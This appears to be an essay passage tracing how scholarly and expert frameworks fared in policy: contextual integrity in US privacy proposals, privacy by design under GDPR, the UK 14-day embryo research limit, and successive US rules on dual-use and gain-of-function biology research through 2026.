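In February 2012 President Obama endorsed the White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World*, which proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. Six of its seven principles closely resembled the fair information practices. The new one, Respect for Context, would give consumers a right to expect companies to handle data in ways "consistent with the context in which consumers provide the data".

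Nissenbaum and two colleagues had advised the Commerce Department to use context to set substantive limits on what companies do with data. A footnote in the White House report cites this advice and her book *Privacy in Context*, and Kerry credits the principle to her insight. But the same footnote cites AT&T, Google, Intel and other companies, which had also told the department that context mattered, though several of them meant that the rules should be flexible.

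Almost everyone welcomed the Bill of Rights. Google expressed support, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the approach solid. Nissenbaum suspected that long-time opponents agreed only because they each understood "context" differently.

The report's explanation of the principle supports this suspicion. Companies could infer consent for uses that consumers would find obvious, such as giving a shipper a customer's address, and for common practices such as fraud prevention and marketing to their own customers. For other uses, a company had to offer more prominent notice and a choice. A mobile game that passed players' device identifiers to advertisers would have to tell the players and let them refuse. A social network that leased profiles to information brokers would have to say so prominently and give users a meaningful chance to prevent it. The principle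 did not rule out any advertising-based business model.

A company that wanted to depart from the context generally had to give people better notice and a choice, the remedy Nissenbaum had found inadequate. The drafters had adopted her term "context" but attached it to a stronger version of the existing notice-and-choice system.

At least one of the policy's architects, Cameron Kerry, wanted this flexibility. In 2014, when the Commerce Department was preparing a bill, he told it in *Comments of Cameron F. Kerry* that Respect for Context was more flexible than purpose specification, because a company could use data for a purpose it had never specified if consumers would expect that use. The White House had also replaced strict data minimisation with "reasonable limits" on collection, to leave room for unforeseen uses. Kerry advised the drafters to "err on the side of uncertainty" and leave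 the details to codes of conduct and case-by-case decisions by the FTC.

He thought companies should act as stewards of people's data, and that a company with no relationship to a consumer should be allowed only limited uses of that person's data. But in some respects the White House used context to constrain companies less than the fair information practices did, whereas Nissenbaum had wanted it to constrain them more.

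### Four meanings of "context"

Nissenbaum's 2015 article examines the comments that companies and others had submitted, and finds four meanings of the word.

Some commenters treated context as a technology platform. Google wanted codes of conduct that kept up with changing technologies and consumer expectations. Intuit, a financial software company, thought that data for routing an internet request needed different standards from data about a visit to a doctor. When the Commerce Department brought companies and advocates together to write a first code, it chose mobile apps as the subject, as if they formed a single context.

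Other commenters equated context with a company's business model. TRUSTe, which certifies websites' privacy practices, wanted industry to keep defining purposes "based on the unique needs of a company's business model". AT&T asked for permission to describe uses in broad categories such as marketing, arguing that the power of new web services was that "content can be used in ways that were not expected or understood". The Online Publishers Association described its members' use of readers' data for targeted advertising as part of a trusted relationship.

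Context can also mean an industry sector. TRUSTe noted that the United States already had separate statutes for credit reports, banking and health. Intuit had found that people expected different protection for health data than for financial data. Nissenbaum herself uses the remaining meaning, a social domain such as health care or family life.

These categories overlap. Nissenbaum quotes the same AT&T sentence as evidence of both the technological and the business meaning. Still, the choice of meaning matters in practice. For example, a free phone app might let people record symptoms of depression and the medicines they take, and the company that runs it might sell these records to advertisers, along with a code that identifies each phone.

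| Meaning of "context" | Source of the norms | May the company sell the records? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology platform | What phones and apps make possible | Yes, because the phone lets the app send them |
| Business model | How the company makes its money | Yes, because advertisers pay for the free service |
| Industry sector | The rules and customs of the industry | Probably, if the app belongs to the software industry; not without the user's permission, if it belongs to health care |
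| Social domain | The norms and purposes of that part of social life | No, unless the company can show that the sale serves health and other important values |

Under the sector meaning, the answer depends on where somebody draws the sector's boundary. The American federal health privacy statute covers the heart rate from Kerry's smart watch when he shares it with his doctor, but not when he shares it with a fitness app. With that boundary, the company could sell the records.

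If context means a social domain, the five parameters can be used to describe the sale. The subject is someone with symptoms of depression, who also supplied the information. The company is the sender, advertisers are the recipients, the information concerns symptoms and medicines, and the transmission principle is sale. People normally tell a doctor such things in confidence, so the sale changes both the recipient and the condition of transfer. The company might reply that advertising keeps the app free and helps people find treatment. But people may record less, or avoid the app, if they know that advertisers will see their entries, and they may suffer if an insurer or employer gets the data. A judgement based on the purposes of health care would probably go against the company.

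The White House principle would probably have protected users less. The company would have had to give prominent notice of the sale and let users refuse. The report also encouraged advertisers, but did not require them, to avoid collecting data that might affect someone's job, credit or insurance.

### The bill that Congress never passed

In February 2015, the Obama administration released a draft of the bill, the *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act*. It defined context as the circumstances in which a company processes personal data, and listed eleven factors for assessing them. These include how often the company deals directly with the person, its brand names, the age and sophistication of its users, and the data one would expect it to need to improve or market its service. No factor mentions the purposes of health care, education or any other social domain.

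If a company's use of data was "reasonable in light of context", the section on Respect for Context did not apply. One factor in judging this was how well reasonable users would understand the company's practices, including through any notice it gave them. The company with the depression app could therefore have strengthened its case by announcing the sale clearly. If the use was unreasonable, the company had to analyse the privacy risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them, including giving people notice and some control. For data analysis, an FTC-approved Privacy Review Board could excuse the company from giving that notice and control if, among other conditions, the likely benefits outweighed the risks. Kerry compares such boards to those that review research on people.

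Under the bill, companies that followed an FTC-approved code of conduct would have been safe from enforcement, according to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review. The bill would also have overridden many state privacy laws, and individuals could not have sued under it. These provisions resemble the conditions for legal endogeneity, in which a standard is vague and industry helps define it.

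Few people liked the draft. Privacy advocates found it full of loopholes, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Advocates Say White House Privacy Proposal Filled With Loopholes*. The FTC thought it fell short of the 2012 goals, according to OFW Law's *Privacy Update White House Drops Draft Consumer Privacy Bill Splat*. Within weeks, *Privacy Monday* (2015), from the law firm Mintz, noted that commentators considered the proposal dead on arrival. Kerry, who had left the government before the draft's release, says it "did not get much traction".

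Congress did not pass it, and AEI's *The Expansive and Expensive American Privacy Rights Act* notes that as of 2024 no federal online privacy bill had succeeded. Contextual integrity therefore counts as dropped rather than hollowed out, since hollowing out would require a law in force. But the drafts show how the drafters replaced the theory's central claim before Congress could reject it.

In 2018, Kerry still considered Respect for Context an important advance. He quotes a colleague, Danny Weitzner, who thinks it would have stopped the consultancy Cambridge Analytica from unilaterally using research data on Facebook users for political purposes. Kerry admits that the language on transparency ended up too similar to notice and consent, and that attempts to write codes by consensus had mixed results. He would add a general rule that companies must put the interests of the people whose data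 they hold ahead of their own. This would have given the FTC a firmer standard to apply than a list of factors.

### Was the theory too indeterminate for law?

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks that the theory of contextual integrity would itself have failed in court, although the history so far suggests that officials and companies diluted a good theory. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis concludes that companies would gradually win if a neutral judge had to use the theory to decide their disputes with individuals.

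Part of the problem is that a judge who finds that a flow of information breaks a norm must then weigh values such as freedom, efficiency, security and democracy, which the theory does not rank. A rule based on consent produces at least some clear violations, as when a company never discloses a practice, but Diamantis doubts that contextual integrity produces any.

People can also dispute which context applies. Nissenbaum has compared using a search engine to doing research in a library, which suggests that Google should keep searches confidential. Google would probably describe its users as customers, or as an audience for advertisers. Even the library comparison can work against users. Diamantis had to show a driver's licence to get his son a library card, so Google could argue that it may require identification before a search. When a case depends on how a situation is described, the side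 with better lawyers and more technical experts has the advantage.

Diamantis also expects mistakes to accumulate in companies' favor. A company that loses a case can change the practice slightly and try again, but if an individual loses, the practice continues, people get used to it, and it becomes the norm against which the next judge measures privacy. Companies can also change norms gradually without ever going to court. Nissenbaum herself acknowledged this danger, writing that her framework "appears to provide no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". Precedents would help less than usual, because a ruling about search engines offers little guidance on schools or hospitals.

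This is a forecast rather than a study of decided cases, and Diamantis does not compare the theory with its rivals. He concedes that the theory may still be the best available. The consent rule makes violations clear to judges, but it also makes compliance easy for companies, which is how American privacy law reached its present state. Kerry pointed out in 2014 that courts have worked for centuries with vague standards such as "reasonable care". But the 2015 draft supports Diamantis on one point. When officials tried to turn context into a general legal test, they produced eleven unranked factors, several of which a company could influence.

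Nissenbaum does not appear to have published a reply. Diamantis complains that she and her collaborators have also hardly responded to earlier critics, some of whom had called the theory indeterminate too. Academic lawyers have mostly been uncritical. Of 151 legal publications since 2019 that mention contextual integrity, Diamantis found only ten that discuss it critically and choose another framework.

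Nissenbaum's 2015 article contains the beginnings of an answer. In it she praises a federal wiretapping statute that lets a telephone company's staff intercept or disclose calls only when necessary to provide the service or protect the company's property. The company may not monitor calls at random except to check quality. This narrow rule covers one kind of communication and identifies the actors, the information and the conditions. A judge can apply it without weighing democracy against efficiency. Nissenbaum also thinks that experts in medicine or education, rather than privacy specialists, should work out the norms for their fields.

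Contextual integrity therefore seems too indeterminate to serve as a single test for every company, at least unless a legislature decides whose view of the context counts and which values take priority. Diamantis suggests both changes, along with bans on some practices, but doubts that the result would still be the same theory. Contextual integrity looks much more usable as a guide for legislators writing rules for one setting at a time, but such rules become outdated, as the boundary around Kerry's heart rate shows.

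### Privacy by design

Engineers have also used only part of the theory. A 2017 survey co-written by Nissenbaum reviewed computer science papers that adopt contextual integrity and found that none based its technical work on the part of the theory used to judge whether a norm is good. Engineers have been more involved with another idea, privacy by design, which means building protection into a system from the start.

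Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's privacy commissioner from 1997 to 2014, developed privacy by design in the 1990s and later set out seven principles for it. Under these principles, designers should prevent privacy problems instead of repairing them, make privacy the default setting, and build it into the design. They should do this without sacrificing other functions, since Cavoukian rejected the view that privacy must come at the expense of security or usefulness. They should also protect data from collection to deletion, keep their practices open to inspection, and put users' interests first.

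The 2015 American draft would have required companies to follow privacy by design. The EU enacted a version of the idea as Article 25 of the GDPR, under the name "data protection by design and by default". An organisation must use appropriate technical and organisational measures to implement the data protection principles, taking into account the available technology, the cost and the risks. By default, it may use only the data it needs for each specific purpose, and it may not expose personal data to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned chooses this.

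The article keeps Cavoukian's demand for protective defaults. Its other requirements are less demanding than hers because organisations can take cost into account. It also binds the organisation that decides how to use the data, not the firm that sold the software, which leaves many engineers with no direct duty under it.

Researchers disagree about what companies did with privacy by design. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan studied the work of chief privacy officers and, in Kerry's summary, documented a culture of active compliance led by privacy professionals. The legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, other technologists, and lawyers for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018). Many of the engineers equated privacy with giving users notice or securing data, and they barely considered it in their design work. Both findings may be correct, because a privacy officer can write a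 serious policy that never reaches the people who build the product.

Waldman conducted his interviews before the GDPR applied, so they show what engineers did with privacy by design while it was mostly voluntary. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argued that companies were responding to the newer laws with policies, assessments and paper trails, and used Edelman's theory to explain why. He has also criticised Article 25 as too vague to require meaningful privacy by design.

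Regulators have since enforced the article more firmly than this criticism suggests. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large technology companies for the EU because their European headquarters are there. In 2022 it fined Meta €265 million under Article 25, after outsiders had used Facebook's contact-search tools to collect data on hundreds of millions of people. In 2023 it fined TikTok €345 million, partly for making children's accounts public by default. An investigator can check a default setting by opening the app, but establishing whether a company's engineers took "appropriate" measures is harder, and much of the evidence has to come from the company's own records.

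## Embryo research, 1984 to today: a fixed limit of 14 days

A fixed time limit is even easier to check than an app's default settings. In the UK, it is a crime to grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. This rule comes from a committee that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired from 1982 to 1984, and many other countries have copied it.

The British government appointed the committee after the birth in 1978 of Louise Brown, the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. IVF gave scientists embryos to study, and no country had a law on what they could do with them. HEW, the US department behind the Belmont Report, had suggested in 1979 that research could continue up to the 14th day, according to the Baker Institute (2022), but Congress never made this limit law.

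### How the committee chose 14 days

*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reconstructs the decision from interviews and government files that became public in 2016. On 9 November 1983 the committee spent a whole day on embryo research. A paper for the meeting counted the letters received so far. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected specifically to experiments on embryos.

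Most members nevertheless wanted to allow some research. They had agreed to ask how much protection an embryo should have, rather than when life begins, which they saw as a matter of belief as much as science. Their staff advised that the public would accept research only within clearly defined limits. The staff also warned that many proposed limits merely reflected how long laboratories could keep an embryo alive, so a technical breakthrough could overturn them. The alternative was to base the limit on a stage in the embryo's development.

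| Days after fertilisation | What happens | Place in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Egg and sperm unite | Opponents of all embryo research wanted full protection from this point |
| 5–6 | The embryo begins to implant in the womb | The committee's staff listed it as a possible limit |
| 11–12 | Implantation ends | The staff listed this too |
| 14 | The primitive streak begins to form | The committee chose this point |
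| 17 | The neural groove, an early stage of the nervous system, appears | Some groups that gave evidence wanted the limit here |
| 20 | Development of the nervous system continues | The Home Office's chief inspector suggested this limit |

The argument for day 14 probably came from Anne McLaren, the committee's most senior scientist, although McLaren's paper on where to set the limit has disappeared. Most cells of an early embryo form the placenta and membranes. The fetus develops from a small disc of cells, on which a line called the primitive streak appears after about two weeks. A disc with one streak normally develops into one individual, a disc with two develops into identical twins, and a disc with none does not develop into an individual. Before the streak appears, nobody can tell how many individuals the embryo will produce, if any. If individuality is what matters, implantation is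 too early to be the limit and the appearance of the neural groove is too late.

Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, recalled that this argument persuaded most members that 14 days "was as good a cut-off point as any". They settled on it in December 1983, partly because some of them believed that scientists widely regarded it as reasonable.

The argument has weaknesses. In *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?*, PET, a British charity for people affected by infertility and genetic conditions, calls twinning an odd basis for the rule, since no embryo in a research laboratory will ever become an individual. Croft thought there was no point at which an embryo becomes special, and called the justification for 14 days "a bit tortuous". The committee admitted in its report that no single stage was biologically decisive, but said it had to make a precise decision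 to calm public anxiety.

Warnock had told the committee's staff privately that she had no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage. She wanted a limit because the public did, and she wanted it to be a number. In a 2008 interview with Franklin and a colleague, she said a stage of development would have been "disputable", because another scientist might find a more important stage, or someone might say a particular embryo was developing late. But anyone could "count the days on the calendar". BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* reports that she also insisted the committee had not drawn the number "out of a hat".

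This is an argument for clear but partly arbitrary limits. An embryo develops continuously, so there is a biological case for a range of limits but not for one particular day. Without any limit, the public would not tolerate the research. Within the range, it makes sense to choose the limit that outsiders can check most easily. The argument will not persuade people who think an embryo deserves full protection from fertilisation onwards, because they reject the whole range. It also gives no strong reason to keep the limit at 14 days once somebody has a good reason to change it.

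### From report to criminal law

When the Warnock Report came out in 1984, seven of the committee's 16 members dissented from some of its recommendations on embryo research. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) summarises the majority's position that the law should give embryos some, but not absolute, protection. Researchers would need a licence, unauthorised use of an embryo would be a crime, and no embryo could be kept alive in a laboratory beyond 14 days.

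Many members of Parliament thought this far too permissive. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned research on IVF embryos. The bill did not become law, and over the next five years opinion turned. Hammond-Browning, following the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes the change to a united campaign by scientists and growing divisions among their religious opponents. When the government's own bill gave members a choice between prohibiting all embryo research and permitting it for limited purposes, they chose to permit it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that studies ethics in biology and medicine.

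The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* combines McLaren's marker, the primitive streak, with Warnock's 14-day limit. No licence can authorise anyone to keep or use an embryo after the streak appears, and the Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days. The count starts on the day the egg and sperm are mixed and excludes any time in frozen storage. Research on an embryo must therefore stop when the streak appears or when the 14 days end, whichever comes first.

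The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* sets a maximum prison sentence of ten years for breaking the limit, compared with two years for keeping an embryo without a licence when one could have been granted. The Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to issue licences.

An HFEA inspector can compare the dates on which a laboratory created and destroyed an embryo, whereas American auditors of research ethics have to look for evidence that a board considered the right questions. Laboratories also have little opportunity to redefine the rule through their own practices, as employers redefined discrimination law. Porter's theory that distrust produces numbers fits this case well, except that the experts proposed the number themselves, before any official had to defend a decision.

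The British system earned unusual trust. The political scientists Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, whom Franklin quotes, find that controversial research has proceeded "markedly more smoothly" in the UK than in other Western nations. The HFEA later approved work with embryonic stem cells, cloned embryos and embryos that combine human and animal material, without the deadlock that similar proposals caused in Germany and the United States. But the HFEA had also consulted the public extensively, and Parliament had backed its licences with criminal penalties, so nobody can say how much of the trust came from the 14-day limit.

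The 14-day limit was easy for other countries to copy, even without the rest of the British system. Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* lists the United States, Japan, China and the Netherlands among the countries where the rule governs research. In the United States, the rule is only a guideline that scientists follow.

### When laboratories reached the limit

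For most of this time no scientist could have broken the rule, because embryos rarely survived in the laboratory for more than a few days. PET's *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* reports that in 2016 researchers kept human embryos developing for up to 13 days. Almost immediately, commentators began to ask whether the limit should change.

In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence laboratories and journals worldwide, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities. The law firm Bristows notes in *Human embryo research* that the revised guidelines called for meaningful public engagement before regulations change. The society could not override national law, so British researchers still had to stop at day 14.

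In late 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, said that research on embryos after day 14 could improve understanding of early development, miscarriage and genetic conditions, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The HFEA considered the objection that scientists should first learn more from the period before day 14, but decided that, on balance, the arguments favoured an extension.

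On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics finished its own review and recommended a maximum of 30 days. Any project that went beyond 14 days would need its own time limit, which the HFEA would approve and enforce as a condition of the licence. The council had held a public dialogue, including a citizens' summit of 110 people. Participants wanted a clear legal limit, research that benefits the public and strong oversight. Parliament has not yet changed the law, so the 14-day limit still applies.

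### Embryos without fertilisation

The 14-day limit works only if everyone agrees on what an embryo is and when it began. The 1990 Act started the count when egg and sperm were mixed. This soon proved too narrow, because scientists can clone an embryo without sperm by putting the nucleus of an ordinary cell into an egg. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the Act covered such embryos. Parliament later amended the text, and the current version, *Activities governed by the Act*, starts the count on "the day on which the process of creating the embryo began".

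Embryo models are harder to fit into the Act. Scientists grow these structures from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to imitate part or all of an early embryo. Lawyers generally treat existing models as outside the Act because they are not embryos. If a future model could develop like an embryo, a court might have to decide whether it was legally an embryo.

A 14-day limit would not work reliably for embryo models grown from stem cells, because they can skip some early stages and their age in days does not show how far they have developed. In 2023 a group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models that resembled 14-day embryos after about eight days in culture. A regulator would have to compare each model's features with those of an embryo, and Warnock had wanted to avoid disputes over that kind of comparison.

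So far, guidance has filled part of the gap. In July 2024, PET and researchers at Cambridge published a voluntary British code under which an oversight committee considers a suitable limit for each project. The biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues have since proposed an ethical framework for the field (Starr, 2026, *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*). France may address the models in its next bioethics law (Willows, 2026, *Embryo research and stem cells in France*).

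### Was the rule simple, or just cheap to obey?

Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, doubts that the 14-day rule was ever a moral constraint. Scientists gave up almost nothing when Parliament adopted it, and they asked for a longer limit once they came close to reaching it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Smajdor suggests that the rule may only have been a symbol of what the public would accept. She also warns that the scientists who promise medical benefits from an extension would gain most directly from it. Norah Fogarty, a scientist at King's College London, replies in effect that the public wants research into miscarriage and congenital conditions, and that this requires studying the stages at which they arise.

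Smajdor is right about the first 26 years, so the rule's spread abroad is weak evidence that it could restrain anyone. American scientists observed the limit without a federal law requiring it, but they could not have exceeded it if they had tried.

The years since 2016 provide a better test. Laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because their techniques fail, according to a June 2026 briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Sarah Norcross, the director of PET, says the limit even discourages projects that would only approach day 14. The rule now restricts research, and scientists have responded by campaigning to change it. If the Act had instead protected any embryo that had acquired "individuality", they could have argued that their own embryos did not qualify.

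Simplicity therefore seems to explain why the rule still works now that it restricts research. Parliament could probably agree on it because it restricted little at the start, since scientists would hardly have united behind a limit that stopped experiments already under way. Even a limit that stopped nobody was useful in 1990, because it let members of Parliament support embryo research while promising the public that it would not go on indefinitely. Lawmakers who set computation limits for AI face a similar choice between a limit that binds now and one that may bind later.

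By the standards used for the earlier cases, the UK adopted the Warnock committee's framework. The Act kept the framework's central demand for limited protection and a clear line, and laboratories comply. A 30-day limit would keep a clear line but abandon the original reason for drawing it at 14 days. The Nuffield Council chose 30 days largely because researchers could then study how the neural tube closes and how organs begin to form. Neither event marks the start of an individual. Some people in 1984 wanted research to stop when the neural groove appears, which would be well within the permitted period.

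Franklin might not consider this a failure, because she argues that partly arbitrary lines last because legislators can change them. But if Parliament moves the limit each time researchers reach it, the rule will delay research without ruling any of it out. The Nuffield proposal would also bring back some of the judgement that Warnock's fixed limit removed. Inspectors could still count the days, but the HFEA would have to decide how many to allow for each project.

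## Dangerous biology research, 2004 to 2026: defining risk by list

The danger of an experiment on a virus depends partly on what somebody else might do with the result, so it has no unit comparable to the days that inspectors can count to enforce the 14-day rule. Biologists call such work dual use, because knowledge that helps to make a vaccine may also help to make a weapon. In 2004 an American expert committee proposed a way to identify the most worrying experiments. Federal officials have rewritten the rules several times since, each time combining a list with somebody's judgement in a different way.

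### Seven classes of experiment

The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) listed seven classes of experiment that scientists should discuss before anyone does them. The classes broadly cover work that would make a microbe more harmful, easier to spread, able to infect new hosts, or harder to detect, prevent or treat.

The committee wrote that these classes "illustrate" the kind of work that needs review, and it wanted scientists to apply them case by case. It modeled its system on the genetic engineering guidelines that the NIH had issued in the 1970s, after scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks. Researchers already described genetic engineering experiments on a form for their institution's biosafety committee. They would now also state on the form whether they judged the project to fall into one of the seven classes. The biosafety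 committee would weigh the benefits against the dangers and refer hard cases to a national committee at the NIH. Private companies would also have to take part, however they were funded.

One case the committee had studied shows why it favoured expert judgement. Australian scientists had engineered mousepox, a virus that infects mice, and their paper raised fears that someone might apply the method to a human disease. Local officials and the journal's editors decided that the paper was, on balance, worth publishing. The National Academies thought such decisions required expert knowledge of the particular experiment, and therefore preferred self-governance to any attempt "to define appropriate or inappropriate research via regulation". The committee also rejected government limits on publication, warning in its executive summary that vague categories of restricted information would discourage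 research on defences against biological weapons.

The committee meant its list of seven classes to start a discussion, not to decide which research was acceptable. It did not object to lists as such, and even asked the national committee to turn the classes into more detailed guidelines.

The government soon accepted one recommendation and created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In 2007 the board made a non-binding proposal for a general test, under which research was of concern if one could reasonably expect it to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The proposal also listed seven categories of experiment, which were similar to those of 2004 and not limited to particular microbes.

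### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two research groups with NIH funding, Ron Fouchier's in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1, a bird-flu virus that has killed many of the people known to have caught it but rarely passes between people. Each group had made a version that could spread between ferrets through the air. The board had to consider the risk of misuse after the experiments were finished.

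Patterson (2012), in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, gives the NIH's account of what followed. In November 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the mutations and the experimental details. This was its first such recommendation. In January 2012 leading H5N1 researchers agreed to stop some of their experiments for 60 days but, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they did not resume them until January 2013. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that it would be better to publish the full papers late than to publish censored versions quickly.

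The authors then revised their papers. Fouchier's group made it clearer that its virus was not very lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. On 30 March the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to let Fouchier's group communicate its data, methods and conclusions, though not in the manuscript's existing form.

The board had new data and a classified briefing by then, so its reversal does not show that the earlier decision was careless. But the dispute does show the drawbacks of relying on judgement. Eighteen experts needed months to reach a decision, a third of them still disagreed with the result for one paper, and their decision could not affect whether anyone made the viruses. The National Academies had recommended review at the planning stage because scientists often present results at meetings long before they submit a paper.

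### Fifteen agents

The government issued its first general policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, the day before the board's vote. Patterson describes it as a three-step test. An official first asks whether a project uses any of 15 listed microbes and toxins, then whether one can reasonably expect it to produce any of seven listed effects. The third step, judging whether others could directly misapply the results to cause serious harm, applies only if both answers are yes.

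This last step closely follows the advisory board's 2007 test, so the policy applied the scholars' test to far fewer projects. An administrator can complete the first step by reading a grant application. Such a filter made sense because, as Patterson points out, one could conceivably misuse the results of most life sciences research, and no agency has enough experts to debate all of it. HHS called the 15 agents and seven effects a "well-defined subset". In 2014 the government gave research institutions their own duty to identify such projects because, as HHS explained, they know the work in their laboratories best.

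The list covered H5N1, the virus in the latest controversy. It did not cover mousepox, so the experiment that had troubled the 2004 committee would have needed no review under the 2012 policy. It also omitted all coronaviruses, although one had caused the SARS outbreak of 2003. Officials knew they might have to adjust the list, and Patterson said they would first see how the policy worked.

### A panel that saw few projects

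The next policy dealt with gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger properties, for example to learn how a virus might evolve. In 2014 the government paused funding for some of this work on influenza and two coronaviruses. In 2017 HHS replaced the pause with a review panel for research that one could reasonably expect to create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. This definition relies more on judgement than a list does, because it depends on how the pathogen would probably behave.

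However, the panel could review only what funding agencies sent it. The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). The magazine complains that the panel never saw the NIH-funded work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH officials have maintained that this work did not meet the definition. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that HHS had given funding agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated", the key phrase in the definition. Agencies could therefore interpret the phrase differently from one another and fail to refer risky proposals.

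The number of reviews may be low because very few scientists want to do such dangerous work, because those who want to do it avoid proposing it, or because agencies do not refer it. To distinguish between these explanations, one would need to know how many proposals the agencies considered and why they did not refer the others.

### The 2024 revision and the 2025 order

Covid-19 made the question political, because some people suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to an animal origin. In May 2024 the White House published the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, which merged the two review systems. It covered more agents than the 2012 policy and required special review for more studies, but it was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists (University of Nebraska Medical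 Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024).

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the research under review. Biosafety practitioners, who would have to apply the policy, were less satisfied. In a study of their views, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) report complaints about ambiguous language, a broad scope and too little practical detail.

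Institutions had prepared to apply the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came more than ten months after that deadline.

Meanwhile, the NIH had to identify "dangerous gain-of-function" research using a short definition, quoted in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). It covered research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. In July 2025 the NIH suspended 40 projects. Even opponents of gain-of-function research criticised the selection, according to Reason. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news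 site Huxiu (2026). Others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. The 2012 list of 15 agents had included neither coronaviruses nor the tuberculosis bacterium. Using a definition without a list led officials to stop work that few people considered a pandemic risk.

### From oversight to prohibition

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) drops the list of agents and applies to any biological agent. It describes this as a change from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. The seven effects remain, in almost the same words as in 2012, but they now help define a ban on funding. No federal agency may fund research that could seriously harm society and either seeks one of these effects or has a substantial risk of achieving it.

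If the research only "could potentially" have such a result, an independent federal board must review it. Whether an agency may fund a project can therefore depend on whether the risk is substantial or smaller. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, but gives no figure.

| Text | Microbes covered | Consequence for work of concern |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 report | All | Expert review, with refusal possible |
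| 2012 policy | 15 listed agents and toxins | A plan to reduce the risk; loss of funding as a last resort |
| 2017 process | Potential pandemic pathogens | A panel advises on funding |
| 2024 policy | A longer list and enhanced pandemic pathogens | Review by the institution and, for the riskiest work, the government |
| 2026 policy | All | Ban on federal funding, or board review if the risk is only potential |

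The 2026 policy is closer than earlier policies to the 2004 report in the range of microbes it covers, but further from it in purpose. The National Academies had explicitly chosen not to look for areas of research to prohibit. They also wanted one system for all laboratories, whereas the policy binds only institutions that receive federal money for life sciences. In the terms used for the other cases, officials reshaped the framework and dropped its coverage of private research. A government working group will consider rules for privately funded work, which would need new legislation.

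Researchers still make the first decision, as the 2004 committee wanted. They must state in writing whether their project meets the definition, and their institution must certify the application. The review board may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises no concern. Researchers who fail to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can now lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. It is therefore safest for a university to send doubtful cases for review, much as Babb found with ethics boards that feared federal auditors.

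The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, promises a "single, clear standard" in place of "complex and subjective policies". Scientists on both sides of the debate disagree. Lipsitch thinks the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall, who had largely welcomed the 2024 rules, told reporters that the new policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research, according to an account carried by Huxiu. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the banned categories are broad enough to impede work on future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's strategy chief, would rather the government spend money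 on safe facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

Much depends on guidance that agencies have yet to write. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised it within 120 days, by mid-November, though another passage allows 180 days. NIH does not appear to have published it by early December. The projects flagged in 2025 remain paused until NIH publishes the guidance and the review board is working. NIH also plans to replace its 1970s guidelines on genetic engineering, which the 2004 committee used as its model, with a policy covering all biological hazards. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses to a draft until 19 October.

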